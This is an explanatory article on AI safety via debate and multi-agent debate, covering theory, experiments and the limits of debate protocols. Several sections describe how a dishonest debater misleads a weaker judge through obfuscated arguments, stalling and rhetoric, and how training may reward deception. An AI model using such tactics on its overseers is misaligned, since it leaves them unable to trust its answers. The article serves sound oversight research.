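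Brown-Cohen and colleagues are a little optimistic in saying that a million-bit input requires only around 20 queries, however complex the problem. Twenty is about the minimum for a question whose answer depends on every bit. Their upper bound grows with the size of the checking calculation, but even in the trillion-gate example the judge reads only 43 bits.

The measure does not count the work of writing a trillion gate values, and it assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. It also treats every query as equally easy, since a query in the proof means reading one bit. In a debate about medical research, the last question might be whether a trial had an adequate control group, and an expert could spend a day on that and still be wrong. Mistakes matter more when so few readings decide the outcome. A judge who misread one bit in a hundred would read all 43 correctly only about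 65% of the time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list debaters with limited computing power and the use of human judgement among their open problems.

### Six pixels of a handwritten digit

Language models in 2018 were too weak to debate in words, so Irving and colleagues tested the idea on pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network trained to recognise a digit from four or six inked pixels chosen at random. Two debaters, who could see the whole image, took turns revealing inked pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The judge then chose whichever of the two digits it rated as more likely. For each image, the honest debater had to win against all nine possible false digits.

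In a harder version, the liar did not have to name a digit in advance and won if the judge guessed any wrong digit.

| Pixels shown | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest wins, liar need not name a digit | Honest wins, liar names a digit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Much of the gain came from making the lying debater commit to an answer. When the judge saw four pixels, its accuracy was 11.5 percentage points higher with pixels chosen through debate than with random pixels, and 37 points higher when the liar also had to commit.

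OpenAI's explanation is that an image probably contains more pixels that point convincingly to the truth than to any lie. In one game the image was a 5 and the liar claimed it was a 6. The liar revealed the curve at the bottom, which the two digits share. The honest debater revealed pixels at the top right, where most 6s have no ink.

In most of the lies that succeeded, the debater claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect that their rules caused this. The best way to show that a 5 is not an 8 is to reveal a blank spot where an 8 would have ink, but debaters could reveal only inked pixels. An opponent can't help the judge if the rules keep it from showing the evidence that refutes a lie.

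The experiment tested only a small part of the proposal. A pixel can't be false, so the liar could mislead only by choosing which pixels to show. A search program chose the debaters' moves by trying 10,000 continuations each time, with full access to the judge, so the debaters did not learn to debate. The comparison with random pixels also doesn't show how much the opponent contributed. Measuring that would require a version in which one debater, honest or not, chose all the pixels.

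The debaters' advantage was also only that they could see more than the judge, so they didn't have to reason better. In Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, Irving says that debaters have to be better than the judge, but that what counts as better depends on the task. Debaters can sometimes easily share what they know by pointing at a pixel or quoting a page, but better reasoning may be harder to share because the judge has to follow it.

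### Two places for an adversary

A prover-verifier game also uses an adversary to help a weak judge, but at a different time. In a debate about the age of Shawna's father, the opponent points out the mistake before the judge gives a verdict. In a prover-verifier game, the sneaky prover's wrong solutions serve only to train the verifier. After training, the verifier checks new solutions without an opponent's help. This may be why Li and colleagues group prover-verifier games with single-prover interactive proofs.

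| | Debate | Prover-verifier game |
|---|---|---|
| What the adversary supplies | Replies to the claim under judgement | Wrong solutions for the verifier to learn from |
| When it helps the judge | Before the verdict on that claim | In later rounds and after training |
| Does the judge have to learn? | No | Yes |
| Does training need known answers? | Not in principle | Yes, to label solutions |

A verifier can miss a trick that no sneaky prover used in training. A debate opponent that notices a new trick can respond to it, but this helps only if the judge understands the response.

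Their rewards also differ. A sneaky prover has the job of fooling the judge, but a debater that can choose its own answer does not, which Irving and colleagues count as an advantage of debate. Both debaters can give the same true answer, so researchers don't deliberately train either one to deceive, and they don't have to define in advance what fooling the judge means. In the digit experiment, however, the researchers assigned one side to lie. And if deceiving the judge wins debates, training will reward deception even if nobody intended it.

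### What the argument assumes

The case for debate depends on four premises:

- The debaters are about equally capable. A much stronger debater could tell lies that its opponent can't refute. Self-play helps because both sides use the same model.
- The honest side can find the decisive flaw and present it within the limit. It can't do this against an obfuscated argument, whose error neither debater can locate.
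- The judge can settle the last point correctly and lets it decide the whole question.
- Training produces debaters that play close to optimally.

Irving and colleagues use the example of a proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied, to show what the judge would have to do. One debater says the first mistake is on a line of page 1729, the other defends that line, and they narrow the dispute to a single inference. A judge who doesn't know the technical terms might still see that its conclusion follows from statements both sides accept. Irving and colleagues expect readers to feel uneasy about this example and don't claim that people can judge such debates reliably.

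One worry is that training could cycle. Both debaters become honest and forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and then one starts lying again and wins for a while. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) points out that training may never find a winning strategy for the honest side, even if one exists. In its model, the debaters don't know the judge's decision rule and have to learn it from verdicts. The paper constructs cases in which opposed debaters can't learn the right answers, while cooperating debaters learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. These cases are a counterexample to the idea that opposition always helps. But the cooperating debaters share the goal of finding the right answer, and an overseer can't assume that an untrusted model has that goal.

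Lechner and colleagues also show that a few wrong verdicts from the judge can cause many more mistakes by the learner. For any constant d above 1, there are problems on which the best learner makes d mistakes if the judge never errs. If the judge errs k times, every learner's number of mistakes grows in proportion to d × k. By contrast, when a learner sees the labels directly and k of them are wrong, its error rate can fall to about the rate of wrong labels. These are worst cases, so they don't predict how many mistakes a typical judging error would cause.

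### When the more persuasive side is wrong

The most obvious objection is that debate rewards persuasion, and a persuasive argument can be false. Irving and colleagues admit that training a superhuman system to be convincing sounds much like training it to deceive.

They reply that the opponent has as much to gain from exposing a misleading statement as the speaker has from making one. They also suggest telling judges to punish any deception the opponent exposes. They considered rewarding both debaters for honesty, but nobody has a definition of honesty to base the reward on, so the two could agree on false statements that sound consistent. They add that the danger isn't unique to debate, because models trained in other ways can also learn to exploit their reward.

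This reply works only if the judge recognises that the opponent has exposed something. Irving and colleagues worry about belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because one already agrees with its conclusion. They suggest taking a majority vote of several judges or giving better judges more weight. The worry was justified. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found that rhetorical tricks shifted people's verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them.

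A debater can win with a false answer even when the judge has no biases. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) studies a simplified debate in which debaters reveal only true facts and the judge updates perfectly on each, but will hear only a limited number. Suppose a bridge is safe only if all 12 of its main parts are sound, the judge gives each part an independent 50% chance of being sound, and each side may reveal ten facts. All 12 parts are sound, but the honest debater can show this for only ten, so the judge is left with a 1 in 4 probability that the bridge is safe. The opponent wins by claiming that the bridge is unsafe and revealing only unrelated facts.

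In the game Irving and colleagues propose, the honest debater could say that all 12 parts are sound and challenge the opponent to name a faulty one. The simplified debate doesn't allow this. Kovařík and Carey think such broad claims, and rules that hold debaters to them, are probably critical to debate's success.

A dishonest debater can also stall. In another example, it reveals a fact that seems to refute the true answer, though a second fact would show that it doesn't. The honest debater has to use a turn to explain this, or several turns if the explanation is complicated. If the dishonest debater has enough such facts, the debate ends before the honest debater can make its case.

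Kovařík and Carey suggest detecting these failures by swapping the order in which the debaters speak. If the swap changes their scores a lot, the debate probably isn't tracking the truth. Irving and colleagues also suggest asking the judge for an opinion after each statement. If the judge is still changing sides at the end, another statement might have changed the verdict again.

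## What if a false argument is too long to refute?

The debate about the ledger works because the opponent knows which half of a false total is wrong. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that people defending wrong answers could often build arguments in which neither side knew where the error was. Their experiments used human debaters and judges, with physics questions on topics including icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string.

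The researchers had stopped several earlier tricks. For example, a debater could make an ambiguous statement and later choose whichever meaning suited it. Their remedy for AI debaters was cross-examination, in which the opponent may question a copy of the debater saved when it made the statement. The copy has no access to the later debate, so a dishonest debater has to settle on one meaning in advance or risk contradicting its copy. The researchers found no such remedy for obfuscated arguments.

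Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a longer number from the same challenge as RSA-260. A fast test shows that it is not prime without revealing its factors. A liar who says it is prime can pick a number X and make two claims, that it has no prime factor below X and that it has none above X. At least one claim is false. The honest debater can say so, but if it could reliably say which one, it could factor the number.

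Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to defeat debate, because the honest side could explain that factoring is hard and that its failure to point out the error therefore proves nothing. They saw no comparable warning sign in the physics debates, where a liar could pick a relevant-sounding subclaim that had about a 50% chance of being true, assume it, and argue from it to the wrong answer.

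In logic, a liar can defend a false statement F by choosing a statement A whose truth neither side knows, then claiming both "A" and "if A, then F". The first claim is false if A is false, and the second is false if A is true. The liar can split each claim again in a similar way, and after seven rounds there are 128 claims, exactly one of which is false.

### One false step in a hundred

Suppose a false conclusion rests on 100 steps, all of them necessary, and exactly one is false. Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither can find the false step. If the honest debater challenges a step at random, it exposes the error 1% of the time, so the dishonest one wins 99% of debates and training rewards the lie. To have a 95% chance of finding the error, the judge would have to check 95 steps, which is nearly the whole argument.

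If the judge rejected every long argument that nobody has time to check, it would reject true ones along with false ones. When a true conclusion rests on 100 sound steps, a lying opponent can still say what the honest one said before, that some step is wrong and it doesn't know which. If half of all such arguments are true and each false one has a single wrong step, finding that one randomly chosen step is sound raises the probability that the argument is true from 50% to only 50.3%. Ten sound steps raise it to 52.6%, and fifty to about 67%.

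Honest debaters can't always avoid long arguments. An expert may rely on experience and concepts that a layperson lacks, and has to replace them with many small steps. When Barnes and Christiano mapped one honest argument, they had around 30 claims with less than half of it laid out. To rule for the honest side on a single small claim, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which they think is probably too much to ask. Even then, a chain of 100 steps, each with an independent 99% chance of being right, would have only a 37% chance of being right as a whole.

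They still trust long arguments that are robust, meaning that the conclusion fails only if many steps are false. If a false conclusion would require at least 20 false steps out of 100, checking ten steps at random would catch at least one of them about 90% of the time. But they believe that many important decisions have no argument short enough or robust enough to verify this way.

### Writing out every step

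The original theory of debate gave both sides unlimited computing power, so an honest debater could factor RSA-2048. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) instead require that the honest side be able to win with a realistic amount of computation, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The judge must also do far less work than either debater.

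The simplest version works like the cross-examination of logic gates described earlier, except that the solution consists of T steps that a person can judge. The judge checks only the step that the opponent disputes. An honest first debater has to solve the problem and write out the solution, and an honest opponent has to predict how a person would judge each step. Each debater's work grows only slightly faster than T, and the number of human judgements does not grow with T.

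This solves the problem of the 100-step argument if a person could check each step. The honest opponent goes through all 100, finds the false one and shows it to the judge. An obfuscated argument needs steps that neither side can check, such as "there is no prime factor below X", and the rules don't allow those. The liar would have to write out the evidence for such a step, which for RSA-2048 could mean ruling out more candidate factors than any computer could list.

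The protocol covers problems whose solutions a person with enough time could verify by reading a complete argument that is short enough for a model to write. This is a much smaller class than PSPACE. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the version of an argument a person can judge may be far too long to write, even when the model's own reasoning is short. Barnes and Christiano had also noted that if debaters can write out the whole argument, a model trained to imitate a human checker could read all of it without a debate. Debate still has the advantage that a real person settles the disputed step.

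People don't always agree about a step, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also describe a version that uses probabilities. In their example, a model reviews the research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. It leaves out one study and predicts that 75% of people would find a clear methodological flaw in it. If the opponent objects, human raters look at the study, and the model wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75%.

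This version needs a limit on how much small errors can add up. Suppose that shifting the probability of every human judgement by at most δ shifts the probability of the final answer by less than Kδ. The number of judgements needed then grows with K², and K can be as high as 100 for a chain of 100 essential steps. A practical version would also need much smaller constant factors, because even for K = 1 the protocol as printed requires about 20 million human answers on the one disputed step.

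### An opponent that only gives probabilities

To avoid writing out every step, the debaters have to go back to splitting a claim and following one branch, which lets obfuscated arguments back in. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, keep the splitting but no longer ask the opponent to find the error. The opponent, called the estimator, only says how likely each claim is to be true, and the prover has to find a mistake in those estimates. The game goes as follows:

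1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. The prover says whether the latest estimate is too high, too low or about right. It also splits the claim into subclaims that together settle it.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another (for example, that exactly one is false).
4. A random draw from these probabilities marks each subclaim true or false, and the protocol works out what that implies for the claim. The prover gains if the result differs from the earlier estimate in the direction it predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
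5. The prover picks the subclaim on which it thinks the estimator is most wrong. The two then repeat steps 2 to 4 for that subclaim.
6. When the claim is small enough, a person judges it. The prover gains or loses as in step 4, with the human verdict in place of the draw.

The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. The prover also gets a small opening reward if a random draw from the first estimate matches its answer. The stakes rise with each round, so an estimator caught late in the debate loses more than it gained by lying earlier.

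Suppose the prover presents the false 100-step argument in a single split. The estimator gives the conclusion a probability of 0 and assumes that exactly one step is false, with each step equally likely, so every step is 99% likely to be true. These estimates are consistent because every draw contains one false step and so implies that the conclusion is false. If the prover now picks a step and claims that 99% is too low, it gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other, for an average of zero. A lying prover won almost every time against a random challenge, but the estimator removes that advantage without having to find the error.

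### What happens to the true argument

A lying estimator can give the same numbers when all 100 steps are true. The honest prover can pick any step, say that the estimate is too low, and gain 0.01 for certain. Whether that is enough to deter the lie depends on the opening reward, which the estimator would have given up by telling the truth.

The designers set that reward according to how stable they expect arguments to be. An argument is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in each subclaim's estimate lead to the wrong conclusion with probability at most ρε. For 100 essential steps, ρ is 100, because an error of 0.01 on every step can be enough to overturn the conclusion. With a single split, the opening reward is 1/ρ². If the designers assume that ρ is 4, the reward is 0.0625. An estimator then loses 0.0625 if it is honest and only 0.01 if it lies, so it lies and the true argument fails.

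The designers could set ρ to 100. Lying would then score worse than honesty, but the opening reward would be only 0.0001, which would be hard to distinguish from random variation during training. Using an argument with more redundancy works much better. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the example of a claim that most studies find a drug effective. If 75 of 100 studies do, the estimator can reject the claim only by lowering its probabilities for those 75 by a total of at least 25, so it must be off by at least a third on one of them.

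| True argument | ρ | Estimator's cost of honesty (1/ρ²) | Estimator's cost of lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps, all needed | 100 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| 75 of 100 studies agree, majority needed | 3 | 0.11 | 0.33 |

The main theorem has two parts. For completeness, suppose the prover can answer every subclaim and its argument is ρ-stable. An honest prover then expects a reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) after d rounds of splitting, whatever the estimator does. For soundness, every prover faces some estimator, with computing needs not too far above its own, that holds the prover's average reward to at most

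P(the prover's answer is right)/ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η is a small error that the estimator can reduce by computing more. Soundness doesn't depend on stability. A prover with an unstable argument therefore loses whether its conclusion is true or false, which is safe but wasteful. The protocol doesn't solve the problem Barnes and Christiano posed, of telling the true 100-step argument from the false one. It does give the prover a reason to look for a more stable argument for the same conclusion. For mathematics, where one false step ruins a proof, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could write proofs in Lean and keep this kind of debate for less exact claims.

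The estimator needs little computation only if each split is small, because the proven bound grows as 2^(3q) for q subclaims. That factor is 64 for two subclaims, about a billion for ten and about 10^90 for a hundred. So the prover would have to split the 100 steps in stages. Seven halvings are enough, with ρ equal to 2 at each one. The opening reward is then 1/256, or about 0.004, which is larger than 0.0001 but still halves whenever the argument doubles in length.

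The theorem also shows only that a good estimator exists. The proof builds one using the right answers, which nobody has in practice, so training would have to find the estimator some other way. A July 2026 version corrects an error in the original theorem, which had defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities.

### Does a stable argument need an opponent?

If a conclusion holds even when many steps are wrong, random checks already work fairly well. *How to Avoid Debate* builds on this to show that a single prover can be enough. Its protocols work for computations that rely on human judgement and whose result stays the same even if a small fraction of the human answers change. The verifier checks a sample of the answers, and in the version that needs the fewest checks, their number grows only in proportion to one over that fraction. When the result depends on every answer being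 right, the verifier would have to check them all. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan have proved that no single-prover protocol of this kind works for every computation.

The paper suggests making fragile tasks robust by rephrasing questions or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This guards against a careless judge, but it doesn't make an argument with 100 essential steps robust. However often someone repeats the questions, at least one step accounts for no more than 1% of the answers, and changing only those answers reverses the result. Prover-estimator debate therefore seems to work best mostly on arguments where an opponent is least necessary.

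### Training a prover and an estimator

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train models with this protocol. The prover and estimator both started as a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. They debated answers to multiple-choice questions about long passages, and stronger models stood in for the human judge. Guan and Hou trained the estimator in every iteration to bring its probabilities closer to the judge's verdicts, and trained the prover by reinforcement learning in every fifth iteration.

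Neither the prover nor the estimator learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% with no clear upward trend, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. Models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did no better, although the largest took four days to train for 120 iterations. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the first subclaim didn't properly represent the original claim, and the next had little to do with the first. The estimator assigned probabilities near 50% throughout, even though it had the passage in its prompt.

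Guan and Hou check the theory's assumptions against these results and find that each one failed. The estimates were not well calibrated, the subclaims did not support the claims above them, the prover did not learn to exploit the estimator's mistakes, and the judge's verdicts were noisy. They conclude that the failure is structural and not simply a matter of scale, because rewards that favour honesty at equilibrium don't guarantee that training will reach that equilibrium.

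The general point is right, but the experiment is weak evidence for a structural failure. The prover barely moved from its starting point, so the models never played the game well enough to test its incentives. The researchers list small models and shallow debates among their limitations. They also trained the estimator for accuracy instead of giving it the theoretical payoff, and included no test with deliberately hidden flaws. Their results show that small models could not learn this version of the protocol, but leave open whether a capable prover could get an obfuscated argument past a capable estimator.

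### What should the debaters minimise?

Part of the gap between equilibrium and training comes from how researchers measure success. Earlier theory measures a debater's loss as the number of debates it loses. Lechner and colleagues argue that this is a poor objective for debaters that still have to learn the judge's rule, and propose regret instead. Regret usually means how much worse a player did than it would have done with the best strategy available.

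Over 100 questions, the responder (the debater that attacks the answers) might face a proposer that is always right and always proves it. The responder would lose all 100 debates whether it studied every answer or stayed silent. Its worst-case loss is therefore 100 either way, and minimising that loss gives it no incentive to learn. Now suppose the proposer is wrong on 30 questions. A silent responder still loses all 100 debates, but one that knew the judge's rule would have lost at most 70. The silent responder's regret is therefore at least 30, and it can reduce that regret by learning to refute wrong answers.

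If regret is measured against debaters that know the judge's rule, low regret on both sides would be enough to ensure that nearly all the answers are right. A proposer that knew the rule would win every debate, so a proposer with low regret must win nearly all of them, and the responder must lose nearly all of them. If the responder's regret is also low, even a responder that knew the rule would have lost nearly all of them, which is possible only if nearly all the answers were right.

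Debaters can't always achieve low regret. In the cases mentioned earlier, where opposed debaters cannot learn the right answers, at least one side must keep doing worse than it could have. The argument also relies on a judge whose verdicts follow a correct rule.

### Yudkowsky and Irving

In August 2026 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for arguing that advanced AI is likely to be catastrophic, debated Geoffrey Irving for 90 minutes at the ILIAD III conference. Irving co-wrote the original debate proposal and both protocols above, and is now chief scientist of the organisation Resolution. The transcript (gustaf, 2026, *Transcript*) opens with superalignment, the task of aligning AI far more capable than people. Yudkowsky expects that neither current human institutions nor anything close to them could do it. Irving signalled strong disagreement.

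The results on obfuscated arguments can support either side. In support of Yudkowsky's view, the case that a superhuman system is safe may be an argument that fails if a single step is wrong, and random checks would probably miss that step. Prover-estimator debate would reject such an argument even if it were sound, and an institution in a hurry might then go ahead without it. The protocols also need debaters of similar ability, correct human answers to the last small questions, and training that gets close to equilibrium. Nobody has yet achieved that training for prover-estimator debate, and there may be little chance to learn from failures with a superhuman system.

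Several points support Irving's view. Overseers don't have to verify every true argument, as long as false arguments aren't rewarded and models can find stable arguments for the answers people need. In science and law, many pieces of evidence often support the same conclusion, and formal proof can handle much of mathematics. The theory has also advanced since 2020, when nobody had a protocol that dealt with obfuscated arguments. A theorem now states conditions under which an honest prover can still win.

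Debate also wouldn't have to be the only safeguard. Irving told the interviewer Tom Reed that he expects the leading labs to rely on some character training, some version of scalable oversight and a lot of monitoring. He disagrees with Yudkowsky but is still worried about the risk. When 80,000 Hours asked him for the right time to slow AI down, he said "Now", and added that a careful analysis would put the right time in the past.

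Much depends on how often important conclusions have stable arguments. Barnes and Christiano think that many important decisions don't have them, while Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect them to be normal wherever people weigh many uncertain pieces of evidence. One question can involve both stable and unstable arguments. In the three-year research plan, dozens of studies might agree that a protein contributes to the disease, so a few flawed studies would not change that conclusion. But the plan could still fail if a single assumption is wrong, such as the assumption that the drug can reach the right tissue.

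## Is this the same as several models discussing an answer?

In the debates described so far, two models compete for a judge's verdict. Many papers use "debate" for a different procedure, called multi-agent debate, in which several models answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. A vote or summary then gives the result. This procedure often has no opponent or judge.

In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023), Du, Li and colleagues gave copies of a chatbot the same question. In one example, they asked how many gems are in a chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy used trial and error and answered 225. The other worked out that there were 140 rubies and 280 emeralds and correctly answered 595. After reading the second copy's solution, the first accepted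 the 140 rubies but miscounted the emeralds and answered 560. After another exchange, both answered 595.

Du and colleagues describe the models as "agreeable", perhaps because of their training on human feedback. Prompts that made them more stubborn led to longer discussions and better answers. In some cases every model started with a wrong answer and the group still reached the right one, which a vote on the opening answers could not have done.

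*Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2023), from the same month, describes a version that looks more like a debate before a judge. One model answered, a second was told to disagree, and a third, the judge, ended the exchange when it judged an answer correct. One puzzle was how many times a circle turns as it rolls once around another circle with three times its radius. Comparing the circumferences suggests 3, and a model that reviewed its own work kept that answer. In the debate, the second model pointed out that the trip around the larger circle adds a turn, and the judge accepted the correct answer, 4.

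| | Multi-agent debate | Debate before a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A more accurate answer from the group | A reliable verdict on models the judge doesn't trust |
| Incentives | Usually only a prompt to improve the answer | Each model gains when the judge favours it and loses when the judge favours its rival |
| Who decides | A vote, a summary or another model | The judge |
| Must anyone oppose? | Not in Du and colleagues' version, but yes in Liang and colleagues' | Each side has a reason to attack the other's errors |
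| Is the decider weaker? | Usually not | Yes, by design |

*Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a review of 141 studies, finds that most of the field has settled on a design in which every model reads every other model's full answer and a vote decides the final answer. The review attributes this to convention more than to systematic comparison.

### What a vote achieves without discussion

Suppose three models each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are, which has probability

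0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648.

So a vote is right 64.8% of the time, even though the models haven't discussed anything. The gain shrinks if the models tend to make the same mistakes. If they all give the same answer on half the questions and are independent on the rest, the vote is right 62.4% of the time. If they always give the same answer, it is right 60% of the time, the same as a single model.

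Voting can also lower accuracy. If each model is right 40% of the time, the vote is right only 35.2% of the time. This probably happens with the rolling circle question, because most models first answer 3.

One model can supply all the votes if it answers the same question several times with some randomness, a method called self-consistency. To show that discussion itself helps, it has to beat self-consistency when both use the same amount of computation. Three models that talk for three rounds write nine answers. In the second and third rounds, each model also reads three answers, for 18 readings in total. With that much computation, a single model could write at least nine independent answers. If a discussion has only been shown to beat a single answer, the improvement may come entirely from having more answers.

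Du and colleagues compared debate with voting. With three models, voting scored 81.0% on grade-school mathematics and debate scored 85.0%, each with a margin of error of nearly four points. The gap was larger on arithmetic, where voting scored 69.0% and debate scored 81.8%. But the debates ran for two rounds, so they used at least twice as many answers as the votes.

### Comparisons at similar cost

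*Should we be going MAD?* (Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2023), the first broad comparison, tested several debate protocols with GPT-3.5 on seven sets of questions, three of them medical. The debates did not reliably beat self-consistency or other ways of combining independent answers, and they typically cost more.

Results also depended heavily on the settings. Liang and colleagues' protocol did worst on medical licensing questions. Across all the question sets, its final answers were less accurate than the first debater's opening answers, because the second debater had to disagree even when the first was right. When Smit and colleagues told the second debater to agree 90% of the time, the protocol went from worst to best on the licensing questions. They chose that figure using some of the same questions, so the result may overstate the improvement. On counter-intuitive puzzles like the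 rolling circle, strong disagreement worked better. An opponent seems to help most when the obvious answer is wrong, but nobody knows in advance which questions those are.

Later studies matched the computation used by each method more carefully. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) used 23 small models to compare three-round discussions among three models with votes over nine independent answers. Discussion beat a single answer by 3.3 to 6.6 percentage points on three of the four tasks. It had no advantage over nine votes, and on common-sense questions voting was 2.3 points better. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) compared the two methods at 980 matched settings. Voting did at least as well in 93% of them, and discussion was significantly better in only 0.5%. The gap nearly vanished when the token limit was high. It was widest when the limit was low, because reading other models' answers used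 up tokens the models needed for reasoning.

Discussion does correct some wrong answers, though these averages don't show it. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, discussion corrected more answers than it spoiled, mostly in the first exchange. Teams of different models overturned 63.7% of wrong opening majorities, compared with 42.9% for teams of identical models. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) found that debate beat voting slightly on average, with many wins and losses cancelling out. A system that used discussion only on the questions where it helps might therefore do better than either method, but the study's early warning signs did not identify those questions.

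### Why discussion alone changes little

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) separated the effect of voting from the effect of discussion. They had five copies of a model answer questions from seven benchmarks, then compared a vote on the opening answers with a vote after discussion.

| Model | Single answer | Best discussion | Vote on opening answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
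| Llama3.1-8B | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |

The vote scored higher even though the best discussions used three times as many answers. For Qwen, the whole lead comes from arithmetic, where the vote scored 99% and the discussion that did best overall scored 76%. On the other six benchmarks, the vote averages 73.2% and the discussion 73.4%. For Llama, the vote still leads by about two points when arithmetic is excluded.

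Their explanation is a mathematical model in which each debater holds a count for every possible answer. Suppose a debater's counts are 6 for the right answer and 4 for a wrong one, so it answers correctly 60% of the time. It then reads three answers, one of them its own, and adds one to the matching count for each. If all three are right, its chance of being right rises to 9/13, or 69%. If all three are wrong, it falls to 6/13, or 46%. On average 1.8 of the three are right, which gives

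(6 + 1.8) / (10 + 3) = 0.6.

Reading the other debaters' answers doesn't change a debater's expected chance of being right. This result requires that the debaters it reads are, on average, as likely to be right as it is. Mathematicians call a sequence a martingale when its expected next value always equals its current value, as this chance does from one round to the next.

Discussion can still make the vote less accurate, because debaters that have read the same answers lean the same way. In this example, a vote among three debaters is right 64.8% of the time before the discussion and 64.6% after one round. If the debaters are easier to sway, starting with counts of 0.6 and 0.4, the vote is right about 62.6% of the time after one round. In both cases each debater is still right 60% of the time, but their errors are no longer independent.

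Choi and colleagues found that the debaters' average accuracy stayed roughly flat over the rounds. Arithmetic looks like an exception. Qwen's single answers averaged 81%, but the vote after three rounds of full discussion scored 67%, so the discussion seems to have made the results worse.

The theorem assumes that each answer counts as one vote, no matter how good its reasoning is. In the puzzle about the gems, the first copy could check that 175 − 35 is 140, which gave it a better reason to change its answer than a count of votes would. The theorem describes a discussion in which such checks don't help on balance.

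To estimate how much better discussion could be, Choi and colleagues used the answer key to stop any debater from changing a right answer. Qwen's average rose to about 83%. This figure exaggerates what real criticism could achieve, because a debater that keeps changing its answer can reach the right one by luck and is then prevented from leaving it. They also tried a method that doesn't need the key, making debaters keep or adopt the majority's answer. This improved the discussions, but the best average was 76.3%, just below the plain vote.

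### Training models to use what they read

*Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds the missing check to Choi and colleagues' model. After reading the other answers, a debater also gives some weight to its own critique of them. Suppose the critique counts as one extra vote and supports the right answer 80% of the time, while the debater itself is right 60% of the time. The critique's advantage is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. The debater's expected gain in accuracy in a round is this advantage divided by its new total vote count. If it starts with a count of 10 and four votes are added per round, the gain in the first round is 0.2/14, or about 1.4 percentage points.

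To teach a model to criticise well, Liu and colleagues have it answer a mathematics problem eight times. They then show it two of those answers and ask it to find and settle the conflict between them. The model is rewarded for both its opening answers and the new one through RLVR, which scores them against an answer key. The version that worked best uses the two most common answers, shown in random order so that the model can't learn to favour whichever comes first.

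They tested the training with five debaters and one round of discussion on four sets of competition-style problems. The table shows the average difference between the vote after discussion and the vote before it.

| Model | Ordinary training | Self-debate training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +0.8 points | +1.7 points |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.1 points | +3.5 points |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.6 points | +4.9 points |

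For the 4-billion-parameter model, 9.4% of answers changed from wrong to right, up from 5.3%, and 2.2% changed from right to wrong, down from 3.3%. The benefit was much smaller outside mathematics, where discussion added an average of 0.2 points across four sets of questions.

The 4.9-point gain also comes from an unequal comparison, since the discussion produced ten answers and the vote used only five. A vote over ten answers would have been a fairer test. When the trained 8-billion-parameter model voted over 32 answers on three of the problem sets and four answers on the other, it averaged 65.0%, compared with 61.6% after discussion.

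Even a good critique helps less with each round. In the example above, if the critique keeps its advantage of 0.2, the gain falls from 1.4 points in the first round to 1.1 in the second and 0.4 in the tenth, because each new piece of evidence is a smaller share of the debater's total count. Over many rounds, the total gain grows only logarithmically.

Discussion also makes the debaters more alike. If N debaters' answers have correlation ρ, Liu and colleagues show that their bound on the vote's error is the same as for

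N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent voters. Five debaters count as 2.8 voters when the correlation is 0.2, but only 1.2 when it is 0.8. So accuracy often peaks after a few rounds and then declines.

In one of their failures, the debaters had to simplify (−k + 4) + (−2 + 3k), which gives 2k + 2. One debater invented a further question about the coefficient of k and answered 2. More debaters switched to this wrong answer as the discussion went on. Liu and colleagues suspect that long solutions dominate what the debaters read. On this benchmark, wrong opening answers averaged 7,121 tokens, compared with 2,227 for right ones.

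### A jury of small models

Models can also discuss a verdict on another model's answer. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 models with up to 14 billion parameters as judges. Each judge saw a question, a reference answer and another model's solution, and decided whether the solution was right. The researchers collected 64,824 verdicts for each set-up.

In the debates, three judges gave verdicts, criticised one another and revised for up to five rounds. If they still disagreed, the majority decided. The best debate scored 87.04%, while the best single judge, Phi-4, scored 89.55% with a one-word verdict. This gap of 2.5 points is mostly due to the choice of models, because the best debate used three copies of the smaller Qwen3-4B. That model scored 87.81% alone, about 0.8 points higher than in the debate. The best debate among different models scored 84.52%, 3.3 points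 below its strongest member alone.

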